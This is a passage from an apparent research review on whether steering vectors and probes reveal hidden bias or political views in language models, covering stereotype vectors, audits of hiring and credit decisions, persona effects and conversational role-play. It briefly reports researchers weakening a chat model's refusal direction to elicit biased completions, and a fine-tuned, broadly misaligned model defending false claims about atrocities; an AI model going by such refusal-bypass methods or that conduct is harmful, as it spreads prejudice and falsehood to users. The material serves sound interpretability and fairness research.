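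The definition assumes that the score measures the model's judgement of competence. If the score partly reflects the wording of the prompt, a difference between "Black" and "White" may not be a judgement about anyone. Even a real difference in estimated competence may have no effect if later layers don't use it or other signals cancel it out. For someone applying for a job or a mortgage, unfair treatment begins when the decision changes. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore advise developers to test applications directly instead of relying on internal measures. Internal measures can also miss bias. *Analyzing Correlations*, the later reanalysis of their work, found that a word embedding with a WEAT score of zero could still lead to a gap of about 0.1 in how accurately a system resolved pronouns.

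A model that shows no difference in one output may still show one in another. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models evaluate male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The models' lists of recommended jobs differed only slightly by gender, but every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1 to 3% on average. The versions also differed in descriptions such as "decisive" and "empathetic", which accounted for much of the gap. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, yet recommended lower pay for them. Reading level is a similarly narrow measure, since two answers can be equally complex even if one encourages the user to apply for a senior job and the other suggests a training course.

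An internal difference is therefore better treated as a reason to test more outputs than as proof of bias. The most useful next experiment would steer the model by the natural difference between groups, rather than a large multiple of it, and measure the change in the probability of "Yes" rather than count flipped decisions. For example, suppose adding five times the difference between experts and beginners raises the hiring rate by 25 percentage points, and two demographic groups differ by 2% as much as experts and beginners do. If the effect is proportional, the difference between the groups changes the hiring rate by 0.1 points. A test with 111 résumés could not detect this, because one flipped decision changes the rate by 0.9 points, but among a million applicants it would change about 1,000 decisions.

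## Steering along bias directions in tuned models

A tuned model that avoids a stereotype in its answers may still express it after a small change to its activations. To test this, researchers add a direction linked to the stereotype to the activations and see whether biased output appears. *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (Lu and Rimsky, 2024) argues that a model that misbehaves after a small change of this kind isn't robust and may also misbehave on some inputs, such as unusual prompts, without steering.

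But the steering might also create the bias it seems to reveal. The same doubt applies when steering changes a model's hiring decisions or political answers.

### Revealing a bias or installing one

Adding a vector at the last layer changes a given token's score by the same amount for every prompt. A strong enough push toward the word "criminal" would make any model write "The accountant is a criminal", even if it had never associated accountants with crime. At earlier layers, the effect depends more on the prompt because later layers process the added vector together with the other activations, but a strong push can still overwhelm them.

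In a hypothetical example, a model writes a stereotype if an internal score is above 1, writes the reverse if it is below −1, and otherwise stays neutral. A model with a hidden lean of 0.6 needs a push of just over 0.4 to write the stereotype and just over 1.6 to write the reverse. A model with no lean needs a push of just over 1 in either direction. A researcher who tries only a push of 2 toward the stereotype gets biased output from both models. To tell them apart, the researcher has to compare the smallest push that produces the stereotype with the smallest push that produces the reverse.

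Steering can introduce a bias. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) studied a vision model with added layers that let a text prompt steer its attention to part of an image. Prompts about jobs associated with women steered attention to a woman about 25 percentage points more often than prompts about jobs associated with men did. The paper traces this bias to the added layers, and the model's racial biases grew with the strength of the steering. These layers are trained networks, so they can encode far more information than a single vector can.

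Tripathy and Buckmann made Gemma-3 12B consistently biased in mortgage decisions by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer. Being this easy to bias is a weakness in a model meant for such decisions. But the training could have strengthened an existing association or created a new one, and we can't tell which from the small number of parameters.

### Stereotype vectors in Llama 2 Chat

Lu and Rimsky ran an early test of this kind on Meta's tuned model Llama 2 7B Chat. They took stereotyped and anti-stereotyped examples from StereoSet, added their own gender examples, and rewrote them as multiple-choice questions with options A and B. They then computed one vector each for gender, race and religion by taking the mean difference in activations between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers.

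Lu and Rimsky then had the model complete openings such as "The woman worked as a". Without steering, it gave stereotyped answers to the gender prompts and refused the ones about race and religion. When they added the bias vectors, the model refused every published prompt, including the gender prompts it had answered before. They had expected the vectors to make its answers more biased. Much stronger steering did not change the result. The model gave biased completions only when the researchers also weakened its tendency to refuse.

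Those completions are mixed evidence of hidden stereotypes. With the gender vector, both the woman and the man worked as doctors. With the race vector, the model brought up racism or harm to children of color whether the man in the prompt was Black or white. The most clearly prejudiced completion, about a Muslim man, came from the race vector. The vectors did have some effect, because weakening refusal alone produced generic answers without added bias. But the paper gives only one completion per prompt for each kind of steering, so we can't tell how often any of this happened.

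The researchers also compared the vectors with each other. In the chat model, the gender and race vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. In the base model, their similarity was much lower and tended to fall in later layers. The other pairs of vectors showed the same pattern.

### An attitude or an offensive topic

Lu and Rimsky suggest that training on human feedback leads the model to treat different biases as one broad category of topics to refuse. This would explain why the bias vectors triggered refusals and why the race vector affected answers about religion. But this explanation also weakens the case that the vectors represent prejudice, since a model can detect that a statement is offensive without being prejudiced itself.

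Every bias vector had a negative cosine similarity with the model's refusal vector. This seems to contradict the explanation, because adding a bias vector should then, if anything, have made refusals less likely. The explanation could still hold if the bias vectors mark content as offensive and later layers produce a refusal in response, since a vector that triggers refusals this way doesn't have to resemble the refusal vector.

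The multiple-choice format could also explain the similarity. The activations in each pair follow different answers, so the vectors could represent "this is a bad answer" regardless of subject. One could check by building vectors the same way from insults, dangerous advice and wrong arithmetic answers. If the arithmetic vector also had a similarity of 0.8 with the gender vector, the shared part would have little to do with social groups.

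Noise could also explain some of the difference between the chat and base models. Suppose two vectors share a component of length $S$ and each also contains independent noise of length $N$. Their cosine similarity is then about

$$\frac{S^2}{S^2+N^2}.$$

The cosine similarity between two bias vectors is 0.8 if the independent noise in each is half as long as the component they share, and 0.5 if the noise and the shared component are equally long. A base model has not been trained to answer multiple-choice questions, so its activations may distinguish the answers less clearly. Its vectors would then look less alike even if the underlying directions were just as similar. Splitting the examples for each bias into two halves and comparing the resulting vectors would show how noisy each model's vectors are.

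### Auditing decisions with gender and race vectors

An auditor can change a model's internal signal for a person's gender or race, rather than push the model toward stereotypes, and see whether its decisions change. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) did this in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* for four simulated tasks: judging defendants from a single statement, rating 1,000 loan applicants, admitting students to college and answering medical exam questions. They tested three general models and three specialised ones, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

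The gender vector came from sentences ChatGPT wrote to reflect common gender stereotypes and traits. The race vector came from sentences in African American English and their equivalents in standard English, including Twitter posts that people had translated. Cyberey and colleagues weighted each sentence by how much more probability the model gave to one group than to the other, so the vectors depend on both the model's associations and the researchers' choice of text.

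For the audit, they removed explicit mentions of gender and race from the prompts. Like Karvonen and Marks, they moved each activation to a neutral point along the direction. They then added $\lambda$ times the vector, varying $\lambda$ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The bias score is the slope of a line fitted to the model's decisions at these values.

In credit scoring, steering revealed gaps that changing the stated gender in the prompt had missed. The table gives the rate at which the model rated women a bad risk minus the rate for men, so negative numbers mean it rated women more favourably.

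| Gap in points | Stated gender changed | Strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Finance version of Llama 3 | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

The names are the best evidence that steering revealed an existing bias instead of creating one, because they are ordinary text and shifted decisions in the same direction as steering in all four models. But the results depended heavily on which names were used. When the researchers included slightly less gendered names, Llama's gap shrank to 1.26 points, so an audit with ordinary names could easily have missed it. Steering also didn't find bias everywhere. In admissions and medicine, most gaps were below one point with either names or steering.

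The sizes are less comparable than they appear in the table. The steering score is the change for one unit of $\lambda$, but the range from −1 to 1 covers two units. For Llama, that implies a gap of about 10 points between the two ends, more than twice the gap the names produced.

The steering range may also go beyond what ordinary text produces. The researchers scaled each vector by dividing the spread of the sentences' projection scores by the spread of the model's probability differences. If the projections cover 4 units and the probability differences run from −0.4 to 0.4, the scaled vector is 5 units long. Steering from −1 to 1 then covers 10 units, or 2.5 times the spread in the sentences. Going beyond the normal range is more likely for race than for gender, since a sentence in dialect is weaker evidence of race than the word "she" is of gender.

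The race results are also harder to interpret because steering and naming the defendant's race in the prompt had opposite effects. In Saul-7B, a model for legal text, steering toward the Black end of the race vector raised the conviction rate by 19.7 points per unit. The rate was also 2.9 points higher for defendants who spoke African American English than for those who spoke standard English. But when the prompt named the defendant's race, the rate was 14.7 points lower for Black defendants than for white ones. In Llama 3.1, steering raised the rate by 3.2 points, while naming the race lowered it by 14.4.

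If the vector represented race the way the words "black" and "white" do, steering along it should have lowered the conviction rates. Tuning may have taught the models to favour Black people when a prompt names their race but not when it only hints at it, as in Hofmann's experiments with dialect. Alternatively, the vector may represent something else that distinguishes the dialect sentences, such as informality. A vector built from casual and formal standard English would help distinguish these explanations.

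The researchers built a second race vector from texts by people writing as themselves or as someone of another race. In three of the four models, it gave conviction scores close to those from the dialect vector. In Saul-7B, the score was 19.7 with the dialect vector and 4.6 with the second vector, although the two vectors also came from different layers. The second vector makes a racial interpretation more plausible, but people posing as someone of another race may imitate that group's dialect too.

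### Steering that changes whether a model answers

Refusals make steering results hard to interpret in other models too. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) compared 30 models in *Bias Similarity Measurement* and concluded that instruction tuning mainly makes them decline to choose. *Silenced Biases* reports that unfair preferences appear when steering reduces refusals. In both cases, a change in how often a model answers could be mistaken for a change in its preferences.

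Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, show how this happens on BBQ, the question-answering test. On questions without enough information, its bias score is

$$s=c\,(2p-1),$$

where $c$ is the share of questions on which the model picks a person or group and $p$ is the share of those picks that follow the stereotype. If $c=0.9$ and $p=0.6$, the score is 0.18. Steering that halves $c$ also halves the score, even if the model's preferences stay exactly the same.

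In Qwen2.5-7B, steering against stereotypes lowered this score in all 11 categories of bias. For religion, it fell from 0.075 to 0.072, while $c$ fell from 0.845 to 0.485. Dividing the scores by $c$ shows that $2p-1$ rose from 0.09 to 0.15, so the answers that remained were more stereotyped. In the six categories that Li and colleagues checked, steering also turned 21% of the model's answers into "unknown" on questions where the text gave the answer.

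In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, the same method barely changed how often the model answered, and it reduced the stereotyped lean in all six categories tested. The answer rate explained more than half of the change in only 17% of the 99 combinations of model and settings.

The Qwen result also comes from extreme steering. The method replaces an activation's component along the direction with $(1-\alpha)$ times that component. Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the component, which is ordinary ablation, but the researchers used $\alpha=8$, which reverses the component and makes it seven times as large. Qwen's score on a general knowledge test fell from 0.545 to 0.318, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Some of the "unknown" answers may therefore come from general damage to the model.

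*Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) used steering to reduce bias in Mistral 7B Instruct. Accuracy on BBQ rose by an average of 12.8 points, but the average gain on StereoSet was only about one point. More frequent abstention could explain this difference. "Unknown" is the right answer to half of BBQ's questions, while StereoSet has no such option, and in the paper's published example steering changed the answer from a person's name to "Can't answer". Abstention can't fully explain the steered model's BBQ accuracy of 58 to 69%, though, because a model that always answered "unknown" would score about 50%.

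### Why a push can fail

Steering can also miss an association that a model has. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The tests used Llama 2 7B Chat, the model that Lu and Rimsky used, with vectors from similar pairs of answers. Steering usually worked on average, but it made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

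Braun traces much of this variation to disagreement among the pairs behind each vector. If one pair of activations differs by (1, 3) and another by (1, −3), the mean difference is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with either. Steering worked more reliably for behaviours whose pairs agreed more closely, and for those whose two sets of activations lay further apart along the vector. However, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 other behaviours and found that this separation did not predict how well steering worked. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that reliability also varies with the wording of the prompt and the layer.

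Stereotypes may be especially prone to this problem. A vector for racial bias averages over statements about crime, intelligence, sport and other topics, and the differences in activations may vary considerably between topics. The model may still associate a group with crime even if adding the vector has no effect.

Successfully steering a model along a direction doesn't show that the model uses that direction. Braun built steering vectors for each behaviour from seven types of prompt. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet their average effects were similar. Vectors that are almost perpendicular can therefore change the same answers.

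### Which controls the studies ran

Four controls would help distinguish an association the model already had from one that steering created: steering along random or unrelated directions, steering at a range of strengths, checking that the model still works normally, and steering the base model in the same way.

| Study | Random or unrelated directions | Range of strengths | Fluency or ability | Same push in base model |
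|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Rimsky | No, but weakened refusal alone | Tried higher strengths, without figures | No | No |
| Cyberey and colleagues | No, but built vectors from a second source | −1 to 1 | Influence of other facts on decisions | No |
| Li and colleagues | Random | Several, up to 8 | Text prediction and general knowledge | No |
| Siddique and colleagues | No | −2 to 2 | General knowledge | No |
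| Braun | No | −1.5 to 1.5 | No | No |

A random direction is a weak control for Li and colleagues' method, just as it is for ablation. Their random direction changed almost nothing, but activations have only a tiny component along a random direction, so multiplying it by −7 still moves the activations only slightly. Li and colleagues matched the lengths of the vectors, but this doesn't help because the method uses only a vector's direction. A fairer control would move the activations by the same distance along an unrelated direction in which they vary in ordinary text, such as formality or pleasantness.

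Testing a range of steering strengths is useful because the effect can rise and then fall as strength increases. *Steering Latent Traits* found this pattern across its behaviours, so a single strength could be too weak or too strong to show an effect. In Siddique and colleagues' study, the best strength was 1.6, and accuracy on BBQ declined above that. Steering at the strengths they chose lowered Mistral's score on the general knowledge test by 3.9 points.

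General ability tests can miss narrower side effects. The most specific check for these is in the audit by Cyberey and colleagues, which measured how much of the variation in credit decisions came from each of the other facts about an applicant, such as credit history. For the most influential facts, gender steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. The steering therefore seems to have had little effect on the rest of the decision.

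None of the five studies steered a base model, although Lu and Rimsky had already computed vectors for one. Steering both the base and tuned models would show whether tuning made the stereotype harder to produce. Tuning would have done so if, for example, a push half the size of the natural difference between two groups made the base model choose the stereotype 70% of the time, but the tuned model needed a push four times as large to do the same. If both models needed the same push, biased output from the steered tuned model would be little evidence of what tuning had hidden.

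A base model has learned stereotypes too, so it can't show how a model without them would respond. Researchers could instead test an invented stereotype by writing pairs of statements claiming that people born in March are dishonest, building a vector from them and steering the tuned model with it. If the model called people born in March dishonest under steering no stronger than a real stereotype requires, the ease of producing the real stereotype would not be evidence of hidden bias.

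## Political directions, personas and the difference between representing and holding a view

A model can represent a stereotype or an ideology without endorsing it. To summarise a debate about abortion, for example, it has to represent both liberal and conservative views. Finding a view in a model's activations, or bringing it out by steering, therefore doesn't show that the model holds that view. Politics is a good subject for studying this difference because politicians have known parties and voting records, and one model can write convincingly for either side.

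### Standards for beliefs and attitudes

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote the standards for beliefs about facts, and the last column of the table adapts them to attitudes.

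| Standard | For a belief | For an attitude toward a group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right about settled facts that the model should know | Readings are mostly right about things that nearly everyone likes or dislikes |
| Coherence | Readings agree across rewordings and logically related sentences | "Women are bad managers" and "men manage better than women" get similar readings |
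| Uniformity | One way of decoding works for every subject | One direction works for management and mathematics, and for women and Muslims |
| Use | The model relies on the state to work out what to write | Changing the state changes decisions about members of the group |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well, and coherence because a measure that changes with the phrasing doesn't identify any one view of the world. Uniformity lets researchers train a probe on topics where they know the answers and apply it to topics where they don't. To test use, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest changing the representation and checking whether the model does worse. If a model represents that umbrellas keep people dry, pushing that representation toward "false" should make the model's advice about rain worse.

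Accuracy is the hardest standard to carry over. Herrmann and Levinstein limit it to settled facts and exclude claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", because there is no agreed answer to check a probe's reading against. Attitudes toward groups have no agreed answers either. The nearest substitute is to calibrate a probe on harmless preferences, as Tang and colleagues did with words such as "happy" and "sad". But on harmless word pairs, the model's preferences coincide with most people's, so the probe could be tracking either. Truth probes have the same problem on settled facts, where what is true coincides with what is commonly believed.

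None of the four standards directly tests whether an attitude belongs to the model or to a persona it has adopted. A model writing as a bigot may have a coherent representation of the bigot's opinions, apply it to many topics and use it to choose its words. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must also be stable over time, for example during a conversation. This matters greatly for political views, because a single line of instructions can change them.

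### Politicians' names and politicians' tweets

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for a liberal–conservative direction in three tuned models with about 7 billion parameters each. They prompted each model to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians. They then trained probes on the outputs of attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention mechanism, to predict each politician's place on a scale derived from voting records. The prompt contained little besides a name, so partisan wording in it couldn't explain the probes' predictions.

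The best probes' predictions for politicians left out of training had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the scale, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the scores. Without retraining, the same probes ranked 400 news outlets by political slant with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, so they were detecting something more general than memorised facts about individual politicians.

Kim and colleagues mostly call this the perspective a model adopts, which suits a setup where one model writes for politicians of both parties. But they also suggest using the probes to monitor the stance of ordinary essays, and their own example shows why that is difficult. In an essay on immigration, the probe gave a liberal reading to "those who support immigration argue that it can bring many benefits" and a conservative one to a later passage about problems. Both passages report what other people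 argue. The readings showed which side each argument came from, but not that the model was only reporting it.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used what politicians write instead of how they vote, testing the tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to 2023. When asked for the party of a tweet's author, the model was right 64.4% of the time. Tam then trained a probe at each layer to predict the party from the activation at the tweet's last token. At layer 18, the probe's direction separated the parties with an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 in cross-validation. Using the difference between the parties' mean activations as the direction gave an AUC of only 0.715.

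Tam concludes from this gap that the model represents partisanship along several dimensions. But the probe also uses a single direction, so a simpler explanation is possible. Suppose the first number in an activation is a party signal plus a topic signal, and the second is the topic signal alone. If both parties tweet about the same topics, their average activations differ only in the first number. The mean difference therefore uses only that number, in which variation between topics can obscure the party signal. A probe can subtract the second number from the first and recover the party exactly. Its high AUC would show that the party is recoverable, but not that the model does this subtraction itself.

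The AUC and the model's 64.4% accuracy aren't on the same scale. The parties' average scores lie 1.94 standard deviations apart, which would give about 83% accuracy if the scores are roughly bell-shaped. Tam takes the gap between the probe and the model's answers as evidence that the model encodes more than it outputs. But training on so many labelled tweets could by itself give the probe an advantage, as it did for Choo and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier.

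### Why the tweet probe detects the author's party

Each tweet is labeled with its author's party, and the model reads only the tweet. If the score measured the model's own politics, those politics would have to change from one tweet to the next. Tam acknowledges that the direction is whatever separates the two parties' tweets, but defends it by citing its effects on the model's output. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) is less careful to separate the model's politics from the text's. It describes predicting how left- or right-leaning a sentence is as a way to detect the model's "internal stance".

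The probe may work without representing partisanship in any general sense. Tweets contain slogans, hashtags and the names of opponents, and Tam doesn't report how well a classifier that sees only the words would do. The probe's AUC is only 0.53 to 0.70 in the first five layers, which Tam suggests capture little beyond surface cues. These low scores don't show that the words alone are insufficient, because the probe reads only the last token, and in the earliest layers that token's activation contains little about the rest of the tweet.

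Each member of Congress also probably contributed hundreds of tweets. Tam describes five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention keeping each member's tweets in the same fold. If one person's tweets were in both the training and the test data, the probe could succeed partly by recognising individual writers. Splitting the data by author would fix this. Tweets that quote the other party to mock it would be a harder test, because their wording would suggest the wrong party.

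Tam steered the model on 150 prompts, mostly about contested issues, by pushing its activations left or right by 15 to 30% of their length. When steered left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" by calling universal coverage more equitable. Under rightward steering, it attributed the phrase "a nightmare for taxpayers" to a real Republican congressman, in a quotation that Tam couldn't trace. When asked for the best places to move to, it recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle under leftward steering and cities such as Oklahoma City and Omaha under rightward steering. Steering didn't give its advice about which car to buy a political slant.

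The direction clearly affects the output, but it seems to control imitation. The steered model reproduced each side's arguments, vocabulary and favourite authorities, as a good parody would. Some results also didn't match the intended effect. Under rightward steering, the model continued "Packing the Supreme Court would be" by arguing that a law expanding the court to 13 justices would be constitutional, a position more common on the left. Ablating the direction should have made the text neutral, yet the model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam gives examples instead of counts and doesn't report steering along random directions, so it's hard to say how typical these results are.

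### Neutral text with a "Republican" score

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, applied the same direction to 84 sentence openings in the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Most were political, but one was about cooking a steak. The base model often took a side, with scores from −0.50 to 1.25, while the tuned model wrote balanced summaries, with scores from −0.01 to 0.39. Tam concludes that tuning left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the output.

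The best evidence comes from steering both versions along narrower features. Steering along a feature for attacks on President Biden made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model still described them neutrally. "Severed" is too strong, though, because steering along the whole partisan direction changed the tuned model's stance in the earlier study. The comparison of scores is weaker evidence because, as Tam points out, the direction came from the tuned model, so the base model's scores along it may not measure partisanship.

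The tuned model's average score as it prepared to list arguments for both sides was 0.169, on the Republican side of zero, although the text was balanced. The average tweet by a Republican member of Congress scored only 0.080. Taken literally, these scores would mean that the model was more Republican than the average tweet by a Republican member.

Tam used a sparse autoencoder to break down the score of 0.169. The autoencoder's features contributed 0.041, mostly from a feature that responds to numbered points, citations and formal style, which were more common in Republican tweets. Another 0.114 was the same for every prompt, and the rest was error. Tam attributes the constant part to the average position of the congressional tweets. But that average has to lie between the two parties' averages, −0.086 and 0.080, so this explanation can't be right unless the paper reports the figures on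 different scales. Wherever the constant comes from, the positive score is not evidence of Republican views.

### What a persona does to word associations

If a political direction mostly tracks whose voice a text is in, its readings should change when the model adopts a different one. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, tested this by changing one line of the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's message. They told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as "an American liberal Democrat", as "an American conservative Republican" or as a helpful AI assistant, or gave it no system prompt.

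In each condition, the researchers put 9,493 common words into five short prompts, such as "When you hear [word], what comes to mind?", and averaged the activations at the last token. They also built 33 axes, including liberal–conservative and good–bad. Each axis is the average difference between ten pairs of opposites, and a word's position on it is the cosine between the word's activation and the axis. They then checked whether words that fall toward "liberal" also fall toward "good".

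Without a system prompt, how far a word fell toward "liberal" was unrelated to how far it fell toward "good", with a correlation of 0.02. The correlation rose to 0.21 with the assistant prompt and 0.75 with the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona the relation reversed, and words that fell toward "conservative" tended to fall toward "good", with a correlation of 0.79. The angle between the axes also changed, and the cosine between the liberal and good directions was 0.39 under the liberal persona and −0.47 under the conservative one. Subtler associations shifted too. For example, "hard" was closer to "good" under the conservative persona.

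The differences between the liberal and conservative personas resemble those between the two sides' actual writing. Kozlowski and colleagues trained separate word embeddings on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, about 69 million words per side. For each pair of axes, they subtracted the conservative cosine from the liberal one, both in these embeddings and for the personas. The two sets of differences had a correlation of 0.67. Associations shifted in much the same way in seven other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The simplest interpretation is that the models learned how each side writes and can reproduce either set of associations on request.

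The model also uses the rearranged associations. When the researchers steered along one axis, such as soft–hard, and measured the effect on ratings along another, such as good–bad, the angles between the axes predicted the side effects. Under the conservative persona, these effects had a correlation of 0.74 with that persona's own angles and 0.57 with the liberal persona's. Under the liberal persona, the correlation was 0.59 with its own angles and 0.44 with the conservative persona's. Showing that a model uses an association is therefore not enough to show that the association is the model's own, because a model also uses the associations of a character it is playing.

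### Fixed probes on contested statements

Kozlowski and colleagues rebuilt the axes for each persona, so differences in the word results could come from changes in the words' representations, in the axes, or in both. Their last experiment avoids this problem by training probes for truth and morality once, without a system prompt, and applying them unchanged under each persona.

The researchers trained the probes on deliberately uncontroversial data. For the truth probes, they used claims based on Wikipedia articles, for example about whether *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film or a romantic comedy. For the morality probes, they used pairs of actions, such as honestly calling in sick and lying about being sick. They built three kinds of probe: a standard linear probe, a probe that used eight features from a sparse autoencoder, and a probe made from the activations for words such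 as "true" and "false". Without a persona, all three were 94 to 99% accurate on new claims and about 99% accurate on new actions. Accuracy stayed high under both personas, except that the feature-based truth probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative one.

The probes' readings of contested statements depended heavily on the persona. For truth claims that liberals tend to accept, the standard probe's median probability of truth was 86% without a system prompt and 98% under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, the median for these claims was well below 50% on all three probes. For actions that conservatives tend to approve of, the median probability of being acceptable was 3 to 21% under the liberal persona and 67 to 97% under the conservative one, depending on the probe.

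A language model sorted the contested statements by party, so some labels may be wrong. Not every result followed the pattern. Many conservative claims scored as untrue even under the conservative persona, which matched the tested model's answers, since it rarely denied climate change in either role. In the smallest Gemma model, the standard truth probe's scores for conservative claims moved significantly in the wrong direction.

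When Kozlowski and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B about contested claims without a system prompt and let it answer freely, it tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones. So being forced to agree or disagree can't fully explain why models look left-leaning on political quizzes, although Tam suggests it may. A question about a specific claim still pushes a model toward a verdict more than an unfinished sentence does. Some of the liberal claims, such as those about climate change, are also well supported by evidence, so accepting them isn't necessarily a political lean.

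The probe readings didn't require parsing the model's answers, but they still depended on the prompt, and one sentence could move contested claims from one side of the probe to the other. Researchers comparing a model's answers with its activations therefore need to collect both under the same system prompt. Otherwise, the prompt alone could create a gap between them, like the one between correlations of 0.02 without a system prompt and 0.21 with the assistant prompt. In this study the answers and activations mostly agreed, so the probes didn't reveal a hidden attitude.

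### Readings that reverse during a conversation

Readings can change without any instruction to play a part. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They summarised its readings with a margin,

$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\big[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\big],$$

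where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the other one. If the factual answer to a single question scores 2 and the other −1, the margin is 3. A negative margin means that the non-factual answers score higher.

When a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the margin became negative. A probe for ethical answers reversed too. The first probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers trained a new probe with opposite-day examples included. It had to identify the factual answer whether or not it was opposite day.

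The new probe's margin still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin became negative for questions about that subject but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. Lampinen and colleagues had taken the text from elsewhere and replayed it to Gemma, so the readings changed even though Gemma hadn't written the strange claims itself. When two characters argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. A story clearly presented as science fiction had much less effect.

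Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in the model's beliefs. The switching during the argument supports their interpretation, since something that changed with every speaker would hardly count as a belief. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard, a direction that has to be read backwards for some subjects doesn't count as a single way of decoding. The same reasoning applies to a direction that reverses partway through a conversation. In some conversations, the same steering intervention also had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points.

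Context can affect readings even when it is irrelevant. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that sentences with no bearing on a claim's truth still noticeably moved the claim along the probes' directions. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that directions for traits such as assertiveness differ depending on the model's persona when researchers extract them.

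### Could a stable reading identify a default attitude?

One reply is that people also play roles. If an actor played a racist, we would judge the actor's own views by what they say and do off stage, not by the role. Similarly, researchers could ignore readings taken under special instructions and look for one that stays the same across many ordinary contexts. This might reveal a default attitude, which would matter in practice because most people use models without assigning them a political persona.

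The stability of ordinary facts in the persona and conversation experiments gives this reply some support, as does *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). In that study, Llama 3.3 70B played historical characters such as Darwin and was tested on claims that the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that an ether transmits light. On the study's scale, 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Training the model on 300 answers in character made it identify as the character 98% of the time but raised the readings for these claims by only 0.05.

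Deeper training had larger effects. Training a model on a written description of a character raised the readings by 0.12. In a version of the model that training had made broadly misaligned, readings for false statements denying or excusing historical atrocities rose by 0.28. When challenged, that version also defended false statements in 56% of tests, compared with 14% for the model trained on 300 answers. A persona that a model only performs may therefore be measurably different from a deeper change.

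Personas moved the truth readings much less in Sturgeon and colleagues' study than in Kozlowski and colleagues'. The choice of statements may be one reason, since physics is more settled than politics. Another may be that Sturgeon and colleagues read the activation at the end of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues read it at the last token before the model responds. Laubrock's swaps between models suggest that the activation at the later position depends much more on the answer the model is about to give. Consistent with this, when Kozlowski and colleagues checked their word axes by averaging activations over the whole prompt, the differences between personas were about half as large. Applying one probe at both positions to the same political statements would show how much of the conflict the reading position explains.

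The scores for the historical claims also suggest that the probe doesn't measure belief alone. They averaged 0.43 after training, only 0.05 higher than before, so they started at about 0.38. That is well above the average for false statements, even though the model wasn't yet in character. The probe may respond partly to how plausible or widely believed a claim once was, which is the kind of substitute for truth that Herrmann and Levinstein warn about.

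A default attitude is also hard to define, because leaving out the persona doesn't produce a neutral context. Gilg and colleagues treat the helpful assistant as one persona among others. Their probe, trained on Gemma 3 27B's default task choices, rated harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, the same probe rated harmful tasks 1.15 points above harmless ones. A comparison probe that used a separate text-embedding model still favoured the harmless tasks, so the content of the conversation alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. The researchers also looked for a preference common to all the personas and found no clear sign of one.

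Averaging over contexts doesn't settle what a model's default political attitude is, because the result depends on how the contexts are weighted. The correlation between "liberal" and "good" is 0.75 under one persona and −0.79 under the other. Weighting them equally gives −0.02, close to the 0.02 measured without a system prompt, but other weights would give a different average. Different measures can also disagree within a single context. Without a system prompt, Llama 3.1 8B showed no link between "liberal" and "good", yet the truth and morality probes favoured most liberal positions. A person can likewise hold liberal positions without liking the label, so "the model's default political attitude" may not refer to a single thing.

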